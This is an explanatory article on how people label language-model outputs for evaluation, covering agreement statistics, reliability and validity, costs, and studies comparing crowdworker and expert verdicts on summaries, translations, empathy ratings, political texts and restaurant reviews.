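# Experts, crowdworkers and AI-assisted annotation in the human evaluation of language models

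## What does human evaluation of a language model involve, and how is label quality measured?

In human evaluation, people judge what a language model writes. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and today's models answer questions, write code and hold conversations. A computer can check some of this work, such as code, by running tests. No such test exists for whether a medical answer is safe or a summary is faithful to its source, so developers and researchers ask people to judge. The judgments become a score that researchers report in a paper or developers use when deciding whether to release the model.

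Some evaluators are professionals in the subject, some work for the organisation that runs the evaluation, and many do short paid tasks on an online platform. In a growing number of projects, a model proposes the verdict and a person only reviews it. How far a score can be trusted depends on which of these arrangements produced it.

### From one answer to a score

Suppose a company wants to know how well its model handles health questions. One question is "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?", and the model replies that an occasional dose is fine. The question and reply together form the *item* that an annotator (the person who labels) judges. An item can also be a single sentence of the reply, or a pair of replies for the annotator to rank.

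The annotator works from instructions. Here they might be to accept the answer if it is medically correct and leaves out nothing that would change what the reader should do, and otherwise to reject it. The verdict can depend on how the instructions are worded. Ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs and, together with certain of them, harm the kidneys, but these instructions don't make clear whether an answer that fails to mention this should be rejected. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives one test of a well-specified task: two experts in the subject would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. Many instructions probably fail this test. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, cites an analysis in which 77% of evaluation guidelines from the main natural language processing (NLP) venues had at least one recurring flaw, such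 as an ambiguous definition or an unaddressed edge case.

The usual remedy is a pilot. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, domain experts revise a draft guideline, and two annotators then label a small batch without seeing each other's answers. The team rewrites the guideline where the two disagreed and repeats the pilot until agreement stabilises, before starting to label at scale.

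Our annotator reads the reply about ibuprofen and records a verdict, or *label*, of "accept". Other evaluations ask for a score from one to five, or for a preference between two replies. One person's label is weak evidence, so evaluators often collect several and combine them. Under majority vote, the reply counts as accepted if two of three annotators accept it. With more than two possible labels, there may be no majority. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which has five labels for each turn of a conversation, uses "majority" when three or four labels match and "plurality" when only two do. Evaluators can average numerical grades instead. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, took the mean of three doctoral-level biologists' grades as the true grade of each answer in one of their benchmarks.

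Majority voting helps when annotators err independently. If three annotators are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 90%. If all three share the same misconception about ibuprofen, voting does not correct the error. Voting also discards information, because an answer accepted by all five annotators and one accepted by only three of the five both count as accepted. For this reason, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the spread of ratings on each item as well as the combined verdict.

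The last step is arithmetic. If 80 of 100 answers come out as accepted, the model scores 80%.

### Why people still label when models can judge

Much of this labelling no longer needs a person for every item. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that labels or scores the outputs of language models. Judges have become common because they are fast and cheap. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for an LLM that does any labelling people traditionally did. Judges can be wrong, and measuring how often requires labels from another source. People supply these *reference labels*, which are treated as correct when scoring a judge or another annotator. Many papers call them gold labels or ground truth.

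In practice, people label a few hundred items and a language model, called the judge, labels the rest. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook included in the judge's prompt. A second expert labelled 100 of those responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The second set of labels shows how often the experts disagree with each other. If two experts using the same codebook often disagree, a judge's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against the judge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) recommends reporting the agreement between judge and expert alongside the agreement between experts.

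The result of the check also depends on which items it uses. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a paper on models' faithfulness to implausible data, labelled 540 outputs for tuning its judge's prompt and kept another 108 apart for testing it. *ShiJianBench* refined a judge's prompt on 300 labelled episodes and then measured agreement on the same 300, which tends to overstate how well the judge agrees with the labels.

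*The RAT* (2026), which presents a statistical model for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer, gives a reason to doubt that enough judge labels could make human ones unnecessary. When a judge accepts many wrong answers, each of its verdicts carries little information, and even a large number of them cannot replace a modest amount of human labelling. Human labels also contain errors, and a judge that matched them exactly, mistakes included, would earn a perfect score. Dev and colleagues advise caution in calling human labels a gold standard.

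### Who labels, and what the labeller sees

Discussions of where labels come from usually list three sources:

- **Crowdworkers** are people whom an evaluator recruits through an online platform for short paid tasks, usually without training in the subject they judge.
- **Experts** come in two varieties. A *domain expert* has professional training in the subject of the item, as a physician has for the ibuprofen question. An *in-house expert* belongs to the organisation running the evaluation and knows what its criteria should capture, though not necessarily any medicine. Researchers who label items for their own paper fall under this heading.
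- **AI-assisted annotation** is labelling in which a person sees a model's output about the item, such as a label, reasons or evidence, before deciding.

"Expert" and "crowdworker" describe the annotator, while "AI-assisted" describes the help an annotator receives. These categories can overlap, since a physician or a crowdworker can review a model's verdicts. Labels described as "expert" may therefore have been produced with or without AI assistance.

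A *proposed label*, also called a "pre-annotation" or "suggestion", is one that a model produces and a person reviews. A *reviewed label* comes from a person who saw a proposed label and could keep or change it. An *independent label* comes from a person who saw no proposed label for the item. The difference between reviewed and independent labels matters because, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found, reviewed labels tend to move towards the model's proposals.

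Careful evaluators hide more from annotators than the label a model proposes. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, an author labelled 504 responses without seeing either LLM judge's verdict or knowing which version of the model had written each response, so the labels are independent, though made in-house. Annotators can also stay independent by judging before they see the model's output. Those for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying what a text implies about its speaker, saw the output only after committing to a first judgement, which the project could then compare with the model's label.

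Papers usually report who did the labelling. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers and found a statement about recruitment in 90.4% of them. Their score for complete reporting covers 21 attributes, including annotators' expertise, their pay and how disagreements were settled, but not whether annotators saw a model's output before labelling.

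### Measures of agreement

When items have no answer key, evaluators usually judge the labels by whether different annotators give the same ones. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 health answers, and each accepts 80. They both accept 72 answers, both reject 12, and disagree on the other 16. Their *percentage agreement*, the share of items with matching labels, is 84%.

That figure looks better than it is, because two people who never read the answers would also agree fairly often. If each accepted 80% of answers at random, both would accept a given answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two annotators assigning categories, removes this part:

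$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, so the annotators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values mean less.

The correction for chance is larger when one label dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, gives the example of two categories that cover 95% and 5% of the items. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so annotators who agree on 90% of items do worse than chance. Evaluations of strong models often have this kind of imbalance, since most answers pass. Kappa can then be low even though the annotators rarely disagree. *Counting on Consensus* (James,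 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes alternatives that are less affected by such imbalance and urges researchers to report confidence intervals. These can be wide. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.5 from 100 answers runs from about 0.28 to 0.72.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, even when some of them skip items. On a rating scale, it can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

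*Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one annotator always scores one point higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

*F1* compares one set of labels with a reference set that is treated as correct, so it is common in checks of LLM judges. For a chosen category, such as "accept", precision is the share of answers accepted by the judge that are also labelled "accept" in the reference set. Recall is the share of answers labelled "accept" in the reference set that the judge also accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

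The 100 answers give these values, with one annotator's labels standing in as the reference for F1:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 |
| Correlation (accept = 1, reject = 0) | 0.50 |
| F1 for "accept" | 0.90 |
| F1 for "reject" | 0.60 |

Kappa, alpha and correlation coincide here only because both annotators accept the same number of answers. The gap between the two F1 values is a more useful warning, because a paper that reported only the F1 of 0.90 would be accurate but would not show that the annotators often disagree about which answers are bad. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* cautions that a high F1 can mask moderate agreement when one category is much more common.

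### Reliability and validity

All of these figures measure *reliability*, which is whether annotators give consistent labels. F1 also reflects correctness, but only as far as the reference labels are correct. *Validity* is whether the labels measure what the evaluation is meant to measure, here the soundness of the health answers. Artstein and Poesio regard reliability as a precondition for validity, because if annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the data. But good agreement does not establish validity, since two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

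Two annotators without medical training may both accept the ibuprofen reply because it is fluent and reassuring and neither knows about the interaction, so they agree on a wrong label. Instructions can have the same effect. If annotators were told to accept any answer that recommends seeing a doctor, agreement would be close to 100%, but the labels would test almost no medical content. James adds time pressure as a cause, because hurried annotators rely on the same superficial cues. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor work, since competent people can read an ambiguous item differently.

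Reviewers can also agree because they saw the same proposed label. The 1955 definition of percentage agreement that Artstein and Poesio quote assumes that the two analysts worked independently. If two reviewers saw the same proposed label, a high kappa between them may result as much from that label as from the instructions.

Validity can be tested with a two-part requirement that *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets out for LLM judges and that applies equally well to people. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and it should change when a small edit alters that property. For example, the label on the ibuprofen reply should stay the same if the reply is rephrased but change if the missing warning is added. An evaluator that accepted everything would meet the first condition and fail the second. Two such annotators would agree on 100%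 of items, but their kappa would be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100% and the formula would divide by zero. Validity also needs a comparison with something outside the group of annotators, such as an expert's reading of the disputed cases or an external reference.

### What labels cost

Pay is the most visible cost of a label but often not the largest. Somebody has to find and train the annotators, and specialists are scarce; *Thomson* describes domain experts as "an expensive, low-throughput resource". *Hands-On Tutorial* (2024), by Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, most of whom work for the data-labelling company Toloka, outlines a labelling project that also includes entrance exams, control tasks during the work and audits afterwards. Each of these steps takes staff time in addition to the annotators' fees.

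Harder items take longer to label. A flat rate per item rewards speed and leaves careful annotators with a low hourly wage, so James advises basing hourly rates on observed completion times. Disagreements add further work, since resolving each one takes a discussion or another annotator. *Thomson* recommends that annotators label independently before discussing their labels, and that experts return only to selected items so that they don't spend time reconciling the whole set.

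Kunilovskaya and colleagues reported the cost of their own audit. Twelve academics labelled 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers, with at least two people on each paper and a procedure for settling disagreements. This cost about €6,300 in personnel, or roughly €150 a paper. Running a language model over 1,995 further papers cost €8,300, about €4 each. Few papers describe their annotation in such detail. Only 18.7% of the tasks in the audit had any description of annotator training, and papers that used human labels to evaluate models omitted training, pay and quality control more often than papers that used them to build datasets.

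## Do crowdworkers and experts reach the same verdict on the same outputs?

Evaluators who hire crowdworkers because experts are expensive assume that the two groups would give similar verdicts. They do on some tasks but not others. Crowd labels have proved almost as useful as an expert's for simple questions about restaurant reviews, but the two groups' scores for the quality of news summaries are practically unrelated.

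Testing the assumption requires both groups to label the same items and the researchers to publish each group's labels separately. Few datasets meet both conditions. The main one is a 2020 collection of rated summaries. An analysis from November 2026 used it to show that the same LLM judge can look good or useless depending on which group's labels serve as the reference.

### Two panels and 1,600 summaries

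*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared expert and crowdworker ratings of summaries that 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency, and relevance (whether it picks out the important content). The experts had written papers or a thesis on summarisation. The crowdworkers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each had at least 10,000 approved tasks there and earned about $12 an hour. Both groups worked from the same instructions.

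Fabbri and colleagues found that the correlation between experts' and crowdworkers' average scores was close to zero. Some of their examples are summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. One system wrote that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 2.0 for consistency, and the crowdworkers gave it 3.4. Another summary was accurate but ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The experts gave a third summary 5.0 on every measure, while the crowdworkers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 3.8.

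Researchers who use these ratings have tended not to use the crowdworkers' scores. *HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes an automatic measure of summary quality, plotted the experts' average scores against the crowdworkers', saw no relation, and kept the experts' scores. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared how individual annotators rank the systems for relevance and found much higher agreement among experts than among crowdworkers. However, according to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), most recent benchmarks for testing automatic measures of summary quality rely on crowd labels because they are quick to collect.

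Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, asked what the split between the panels does to the evaluation of an LLM judge. The judges were six versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each scored all 1,600 summaries, and Narayanan correlated its scores with each panel's averages. These are the results for the largest judge and for the human panels, averaged over the four qualities:

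| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and expert panel | 0.55 |
| Judge and crowd panel | 0.04 |
| Expert panel and crowd panel | 0.04 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.76 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.62 |

A weak judge probably does not explain the second row, since the third row shows that the experts predict the crowd's scores no better than the judge does. From the smallest judge model to the largest, the correlation with the experts rises from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeds 0.06. The crowdworkers were not clicking at random, because random scores would not correlate at 0.62.

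### Consistent scores that do not separate the systems

If the crowdworkers agree with one another, their scores must depend on something. Narayanan looked for it with a statistic called *eta squared*, the share of the variation in a set of scores that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between group averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

Suppose two systems each summarise the same two articles. System A's summaries score 5 and 4, and system B's score 2 and 1. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances of the four scores from it add up to 10. Replacing each score with its system's average, 4.5 for A and 1.5 for B, reduces that sum to 9. Eta squared by system is therefore 0.9, meaning that differences between the systems account for 90% of the variation in scores. Grouping the scores by article instead gives averages of 3.5 and 2.5 and an eta squared of 0.1.

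In the SummEval data, the system that wrote the summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, depending on which quality they were rating. For the crowdworkers' averages, the share is about 1%, which is what shuffled scores would produce with 16 systems and 1,600 summaries. People usually collect such ratings to find out which system is better, and the crowdworkers' scores contain no detectable information about that.

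A standard reliability check would not have given any warning. It starts from the correlation between two single raters, $R_1$, and estimates how reliable the average of $k$ such raters is:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For coherence, $R_1$ is 0.49 among the crowdworkers, so the average of five has a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.79 for the average of the three experts. The formula uses only agreement within one group, so it cannot show whether the labels are valid. A common correction for noisy labels has the same limitation, because it divides the judge's correlation by the square root of the reliability. On coherence it would raise the judge's correlation with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033, so a researcher who had only the crowd's labels would conclude that the labels were sound and the judge was worthless.

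It is still unclear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Narayanan says their ratings vary mainly by source article, but that seems too strong. The article accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's average scores, compared with 6% if the scores were shuffled. Since about 83% of the variation is consistent across workers, most of their agreement must come from features of individual summaries that have little to do with the article or the system. Length doesn't explain the agreement, because it barely correlates with the crowd's scores. Nor does a general impression of quality that spilled over into all four ratings, because the crowd's overall score correlates with the experts' overall score at only 0.07.

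A mix-up in the released file could explain all of this. If the file attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the five scores in each set would still agree with each other, but they would have no relation to the systems or to the experts' scores. Narayanan checked that the file contains the right number of scores and reproduces the published agreement figures, but neither check would detect such a mix-up. This is only a conjecture, though it suggests some caution about treating SummEval as typical of crowd work.

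Another limit of the comparison is that only the experts revised their scores. After a first round, they reconsidered scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and they could see their colleagues' scores. This raised their Krippendorff's alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers had a single round and reached 0.49, so they were more consistent than the experts had been before revising. The extra round may well have made the experts' averages easier for a judge to match, but it cannot explain why the judge fails to match the crowd, since that correlation doesn't involve expert scores.

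Narayanan also tested only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, and did not show that either panel is right. The judge's agreement with the experts is some evidence in their favour, though a model and a summarisation researcher could share preferences. Narayanan draws a conclusion about how researchers commission labels, and warns against reading it as proof that crowdworkers do poor work.

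### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers had faced a similar problem five years earlier. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people rate the competing systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings for translations from the 2020 competition, from English into German and from Chinese into English. For each language pair they chose ten translations of the test set, two or three by people and the rest by machines. The raters did not know which were which.

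Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence, with the whole document in view. A major error cost five points, most minor ones cost one, and a segment too garbled to analyse cost 25. Freitag and colleagues treated the resulting scores as their best estimate of quality. For comparison, a separate group of professionals gave each segment a simple score from 0 to 6, and so did a group of crowdworkers. The table shows how some of the translations from Chinese ranked under each method:

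| Translation | WMT 2020, crowd | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The competition's raters had ranked a human translation last of the nine they scored, but both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. DiDi's system fell from second to ninth. Across all the translations from Chinese, the competition's ranking correlated negatively with the error-marking ranking. Freitag and colleagues also found that most automatic measures tracked the professionals' error marking better than the competition's human ratings did, much as Narayanan's judge tracked the experts better than the crowd.

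Only part of this is due to the use of crowdworkers. For Chinese, the competition's crowdworkers compared each translation with a human reference translation, not with the Chinese original. For German, the competition used researchers and translators, so the low correlation that Freitag and colleagues report there is little evidence about crowdworkers. The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns of the table, where crowdworkers and professionals used the same scale and saw the same material, though each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ones.

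In that comparison, how closely the crowd agreed with the professionals depends on the language pair. The rank correlation between the two groups, calculated from the published rankings, is about 0.94 for English to German, which means they put the ten translations in nearly the same order. For Chinese to English it is about 0.34.

The field has since moved towards professionals. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes error marking by experts as the usual gold standard in WMT's competitions for automatic measures. Fifteen professional translators supplied the labels for three language pairs in 2022.

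### Empathy, political texts and restaurant reviews

Three more recent comparisons found smaller gaps. All three used human-written texts, so they are less directly relevant to the evaluation of language models.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* covers 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three communication specialists, who co-wrote the paper, answered the same questions that crowdworkers had answered, 21 in total across four datasets. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and an LLM, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Agreement between the experts and the crowd was therefore well above the level in SummEval but far below the agreement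 among the experts.

The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For 48% of the replies that experts judged dismissive in one dataset, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts differed in this way. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts took it as brushing the problem aside, but four crowdworkers put it under four different headings.

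In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a passage concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers, all doctoral students in politics and government, labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them, and 13 LLMs labelled the same texts. Each of the 165 crowdworkers labelled 20 texts from one study, half of them texts on which the LLMs had agreed most and half texts on which they had disagreed most.

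On the 20-text samples, agreement with the three students (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.33 for the LLMs and 0.20 for the crowdworkers. The LLMs were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 studies. Both averages are low partly because the samples contain many disputed texts, and the students often disagreed with each other too. The crowdworkers' alpha ranged by subject from 0.43, on whether a news item portrays Western countries as dysfunctional, to −0.15 on gun control, where the LLMs' alpha was just as low.

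The smallest gap between crowdworkers and experts comes from a study of German restaurant reviews. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers, students, an LLM and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences. In the easier of two versions of the task, annotators chose what a sentence was about from five categories, such as food or service, and said whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being praised or criticised. Three crowdworkers labelled each sentence in each version, at a cost of about £0.41 per sentence, and a majority vote decided the label.

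Donhauser and colleagues did not compare the crowd's labels with the expert's one by one. They trained language models on each set of labels and then tested the models on 924 other sentences, which two experts had labelled. The scores below are F1 values out of 100, with the ranges covering four ways of building a model:

| Source of training labels | Choosing categories | Also marking the words |
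|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 77.0–86.0 | 51.3–65.5 |
| Students | 77.8–86.4 | 56.8–69.3 |
| LLM | 77.4–85.6 | 57.4–66.2 |
| Expert | 78.3–86.4 | 61.7–71.5 |

When annotators only chose categories, the same kind of model scored at most 1.3 F1 points lower with crowd labels than with expert labels. When annotators also had to mark the words, the gap was 5 to 13 points. Agreement among the crowdworkers also fell, from an F1 of 79 to 32. They marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into several pieces.

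This is an indirect test, because a model can learn the right pattern from labels that contain scattered mistakes. The expert labels also had an advantage, because one doctoral student produced them by correcting the dataset's existing labels, which the student had helped to curate. The student kept 1,333 labels, revised 92 and removed 10. Even so, the near-tie on the easier task is good evidence that crowd labels can sometimes replace an expert's.

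### What separates the tasks

The restaurant study comes closest to a controlled experiment because the sentences stayed the same and only the task changed. It suggests that crowdworkers do better when they choose from a short list than when they decide where an answer begins and ends. But a short list is not enough, since the political texts needed only a yes or a no and the SummEval ratings only a number from 1 to 5.

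Familiarity probably matters more. Anyone who has eaten out can recognise a complaint about the service. The crowd's alpha with the three students was 0.02 on "climate securitisation", an international relations term for presenting climate change as a threat to security, compared with 0.36 on fiscal policy. Gun control is an exception to the pattern, though, because it is a familiar subject in the United States, where Nakamura and colleagues recruited their workers. Workers who knew more about politics, followed the news more closely or had more education also did not agree noticeably better with the students, once the analysis accounted for their task.

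Crowdworkers may differ from experts because of inattention or misread instructions at least as much as missing expertise. For two of the 14 studies, on climate securitisation and fiscal policy, Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five political scientists who specialise in the subject. On texts that the LLMs had agreed about, the specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time, but the crowdworkers matched them only 68% of the time. On the disputed texts, the specialists agreed with one another 60% of the time, and the crowdworkers matched them 66% of the time. Lack of knowledge should hurt most on difficult texts, but the crowd fell short on the easy ones, which a careful reader with the definition to hand should have been able to label. This evidence is weak, however, because it rests on only 20 texts per study.

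Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, judging whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, and gave the old and new versions to different workers. The clearer rules made the crowdworkers more consistent with each other, raising their alpha from 0.05 to 0.36. It is less certain that the rules brought them closer to the trained students, because agreement between the two groups rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. The students' agreement with each other also rose, from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64.

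Crowdworkers also seem to agree more with experts when the question is about something visible in the text. In the empathy data, the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.51 on whether a reply explores the other person's experiences and 0.43 on whether it encourages them to say more. A reader can answer both largely by checking whether the reply asks questions. Kappa was 0.20 or less on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated or accepted. Practical advice is just as visible as questions are, but the crowd's kappa with the experts on it was only 0.34, even though the experts agreed closely with each other (0.69 to 0.81). Across all 21 questions, agreement among the experts was only weakly correlated with the crowd's agreement with them (0.17). Evaluators therefore can't assume that crowdworkers will match experts on a question just because the experts agree with each other.

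Agreement between crowdworkers and experts also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. In the translation study, the professionals' average scores for the machine translations into German ranged from 3.32 to 3.95 on the 0–6 scale, and the human translations scored higher still. With differences that large, a crowd can misjudge many single sentences and still rank the systems correctly. The eight machine translations from Chinese all scored between 3.89 and 4.03, so small errors of judgement are enough to change their order. Differences are often small when developers compare two versions of the same model, which makes this a concern for current evaluations. Close scores don't explain every crowd error, however, since the professionals scored the human translation that the crowd ranked seventh well above the machine translations.

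All of these comparisons treat the trained group as the standard, and for some questions that may be wrong. One of the empathy datasets includes ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of its nine questions, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* cautions that the crowdworkers and support seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. Still, when an evaluation measures whether users feel supported, an expert's rating is only an estimate of how they feel, whereas ordinary readers' feelings are irrelevant to whether a summary contradicts its source.

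Evaluators have to check whether crowd labels are good enough for a task, because no single feature of the task settles this in advance. They can have experts label a sample of the same items and see whether the two groups' scores correlate. If the aim is to rank systems, Narayanan suggests also calculating eta squared by system, which requires no further labels. If the value is near chance, the labels cannot support a ranking, but a high value does not prove that they can, because raters may be separating the systems for the wrong reason. In SummEval, the system explains 34% of the variation in summary length, so raters who simply rewarded long summaries would also produce a high value.

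Outsiders can rarely run these checks on published data. Narayanan examined 13 public resources that researchers use to validate LLM judges and found only one, SummEval, that allowed the full comparison. Some had a single group of annotators, and others included only combined labels, so outsiders can't tell whether the groups disagreed.

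## What limits evaluation by crowdworkers?

Even when crowdworkers can judge a task, the evaluator still has to find people on a platform who will do it well, teach them the task in a few minutes, keep them attentive and pay several of them for each item. Since 2023, some workers have also been asking a chatbot for the answer, and the evaluator usually cannot tell which ones.

### Finding, teaching and checking workers

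Platforms let evaluators filter workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted and paid for. The filter does little because clients accept nearly everything. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. Clients had approved about 99.7% of the submissions they ruled on.

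A test on the task itself is far more selective. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited Prolific workers to find errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. Workers marked the faulty words and chose one of six error types. To take the qualification test, they needed English as their first language, an approval rate above 99% and more than 100 submissions. Of the 230 who took it, 50 passed and 45 went on to do the main task. The test paid an average of £9.58 an hour, whether or not workers passed, and the main task paid £10.70.

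To pass, workers needed an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' labels on five hand-picked texts, with partial credit for overlapping phrases. This was demanding, since the researchers' F1 with one another averaged only 0.444 on the 12 texts from which those five came. Even so, the selected workers made many mistakes. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 of these workers' error annotations and judged 49 correct and 31 wrong. Another 17 marked real errors but put them in the wrong category, and the rest were partly correct or undecidable. The strongest language models in the study mostly agreed with the crowdworkers at least as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

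Crowdworkers' training has to be short when the job lasts only minutes. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sort segments of research abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. Workers first watched a video, read the instructions and labelled a practice abstract. This qualification stage cost a quarter of the $4,508 the researchers spent on the crowd. More training would not have removed every error, because some segments were ambiguous. Of 200 segments on which the best crowd labels differed from an expert's, the researchers found that 65 could fit two categories.

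Workers who pass a test may still lose interest later. He et al. released the abstracts in four batches and barred underperforming workers after each one, removing 152 of 415 in total, all of whom had qualified. To identify them, one of the researchers labelled 10 of the 50 abstracts in every batch, so a fifth of the dataset still needed in-house labels. Kasner et al. also used their own labels to check workers, including 7 texts they had already labelled among the 32 in each worker's batch.

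Having several crowdworkers annotate each text is still expensive. Kasner and colleagues put the cost of crowd annotation at about $500 per 1,000 texts, so five annotators per text would cost about $2,500 per 1,000. Only 475 of their 1,200 texts received a second annotator.

### What extra votes can repair

Suppose an odd number of workers, $n$, each answer a yes-or-no question. If each is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

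$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum adds the chances that exactly $k$ workers are right, for every $k$ that makes a majority. For five workers who are each right 75% of the time, the chances of three, four and five correct answers are 0.264, 0.396 and 0.237. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time.

Real gains can be much smaller. In one fact-checking experiment, majority voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. Uneven difficulty alone could keep the gain this small. Suppose workers are right 95% of the time on half the items and 55% of the time on the other half, for an average of 75%. A majority vote of five workers raises accuracy to 99.9% on the easy items but only to 59% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy is about 80%.

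Errors that workers share do more damage than individual ones. If a misleading answer fools most people, so that each worker has only a 20% chance of being right, a majority of five is right just 6% of the time. Paying for more votes then makes a wrong majority more likely. Real items do differ in difficulty. Nakamura and colleagues found that crowdworkers disagreed most about the same political texts that divided trained students and language models.

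Voting can also fail because many of the workers label inaccurately. In the study by He and colleagues, most workers were right on 20% to 30% of the segments, little better than guessing among five categories. Twenty workers labelled each segment on each of two versions of the labelling page, and a plain majority vote was right on only 48% of segments with one version and 44% with the other.

A better method gives reliable workers more weight. The *one-coin Dawid–Skene* algorithm starts from provisional labels and estimates each worker's accuracy from how often the worker matches them. It then recalculates the labels with weighted votes and repeats both steps until the results settle. If there are $K$ categories and a worker's errors fall evenly across the wrong ones, the weight of a worker with accuracy $p$ is

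$$w = \log \frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

With five categories, a worker who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 2.8, and one who is right 25% of the time has a weight of 0.29. One good worker can therefore outvote nine poor ones. The algorithm works without an answer key, but it can go wrong if poor workers agree with one another often enough to look reliable.

The table shows how He and colleagues' results changed with the method on the more elaborate of their two labelling pages. Accuracy means agreement with a biomedical expert.

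| Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, all workers | 44.2% |
| Weighted vote, all workers | 51.7% |
| Weighted vote, without barred workers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
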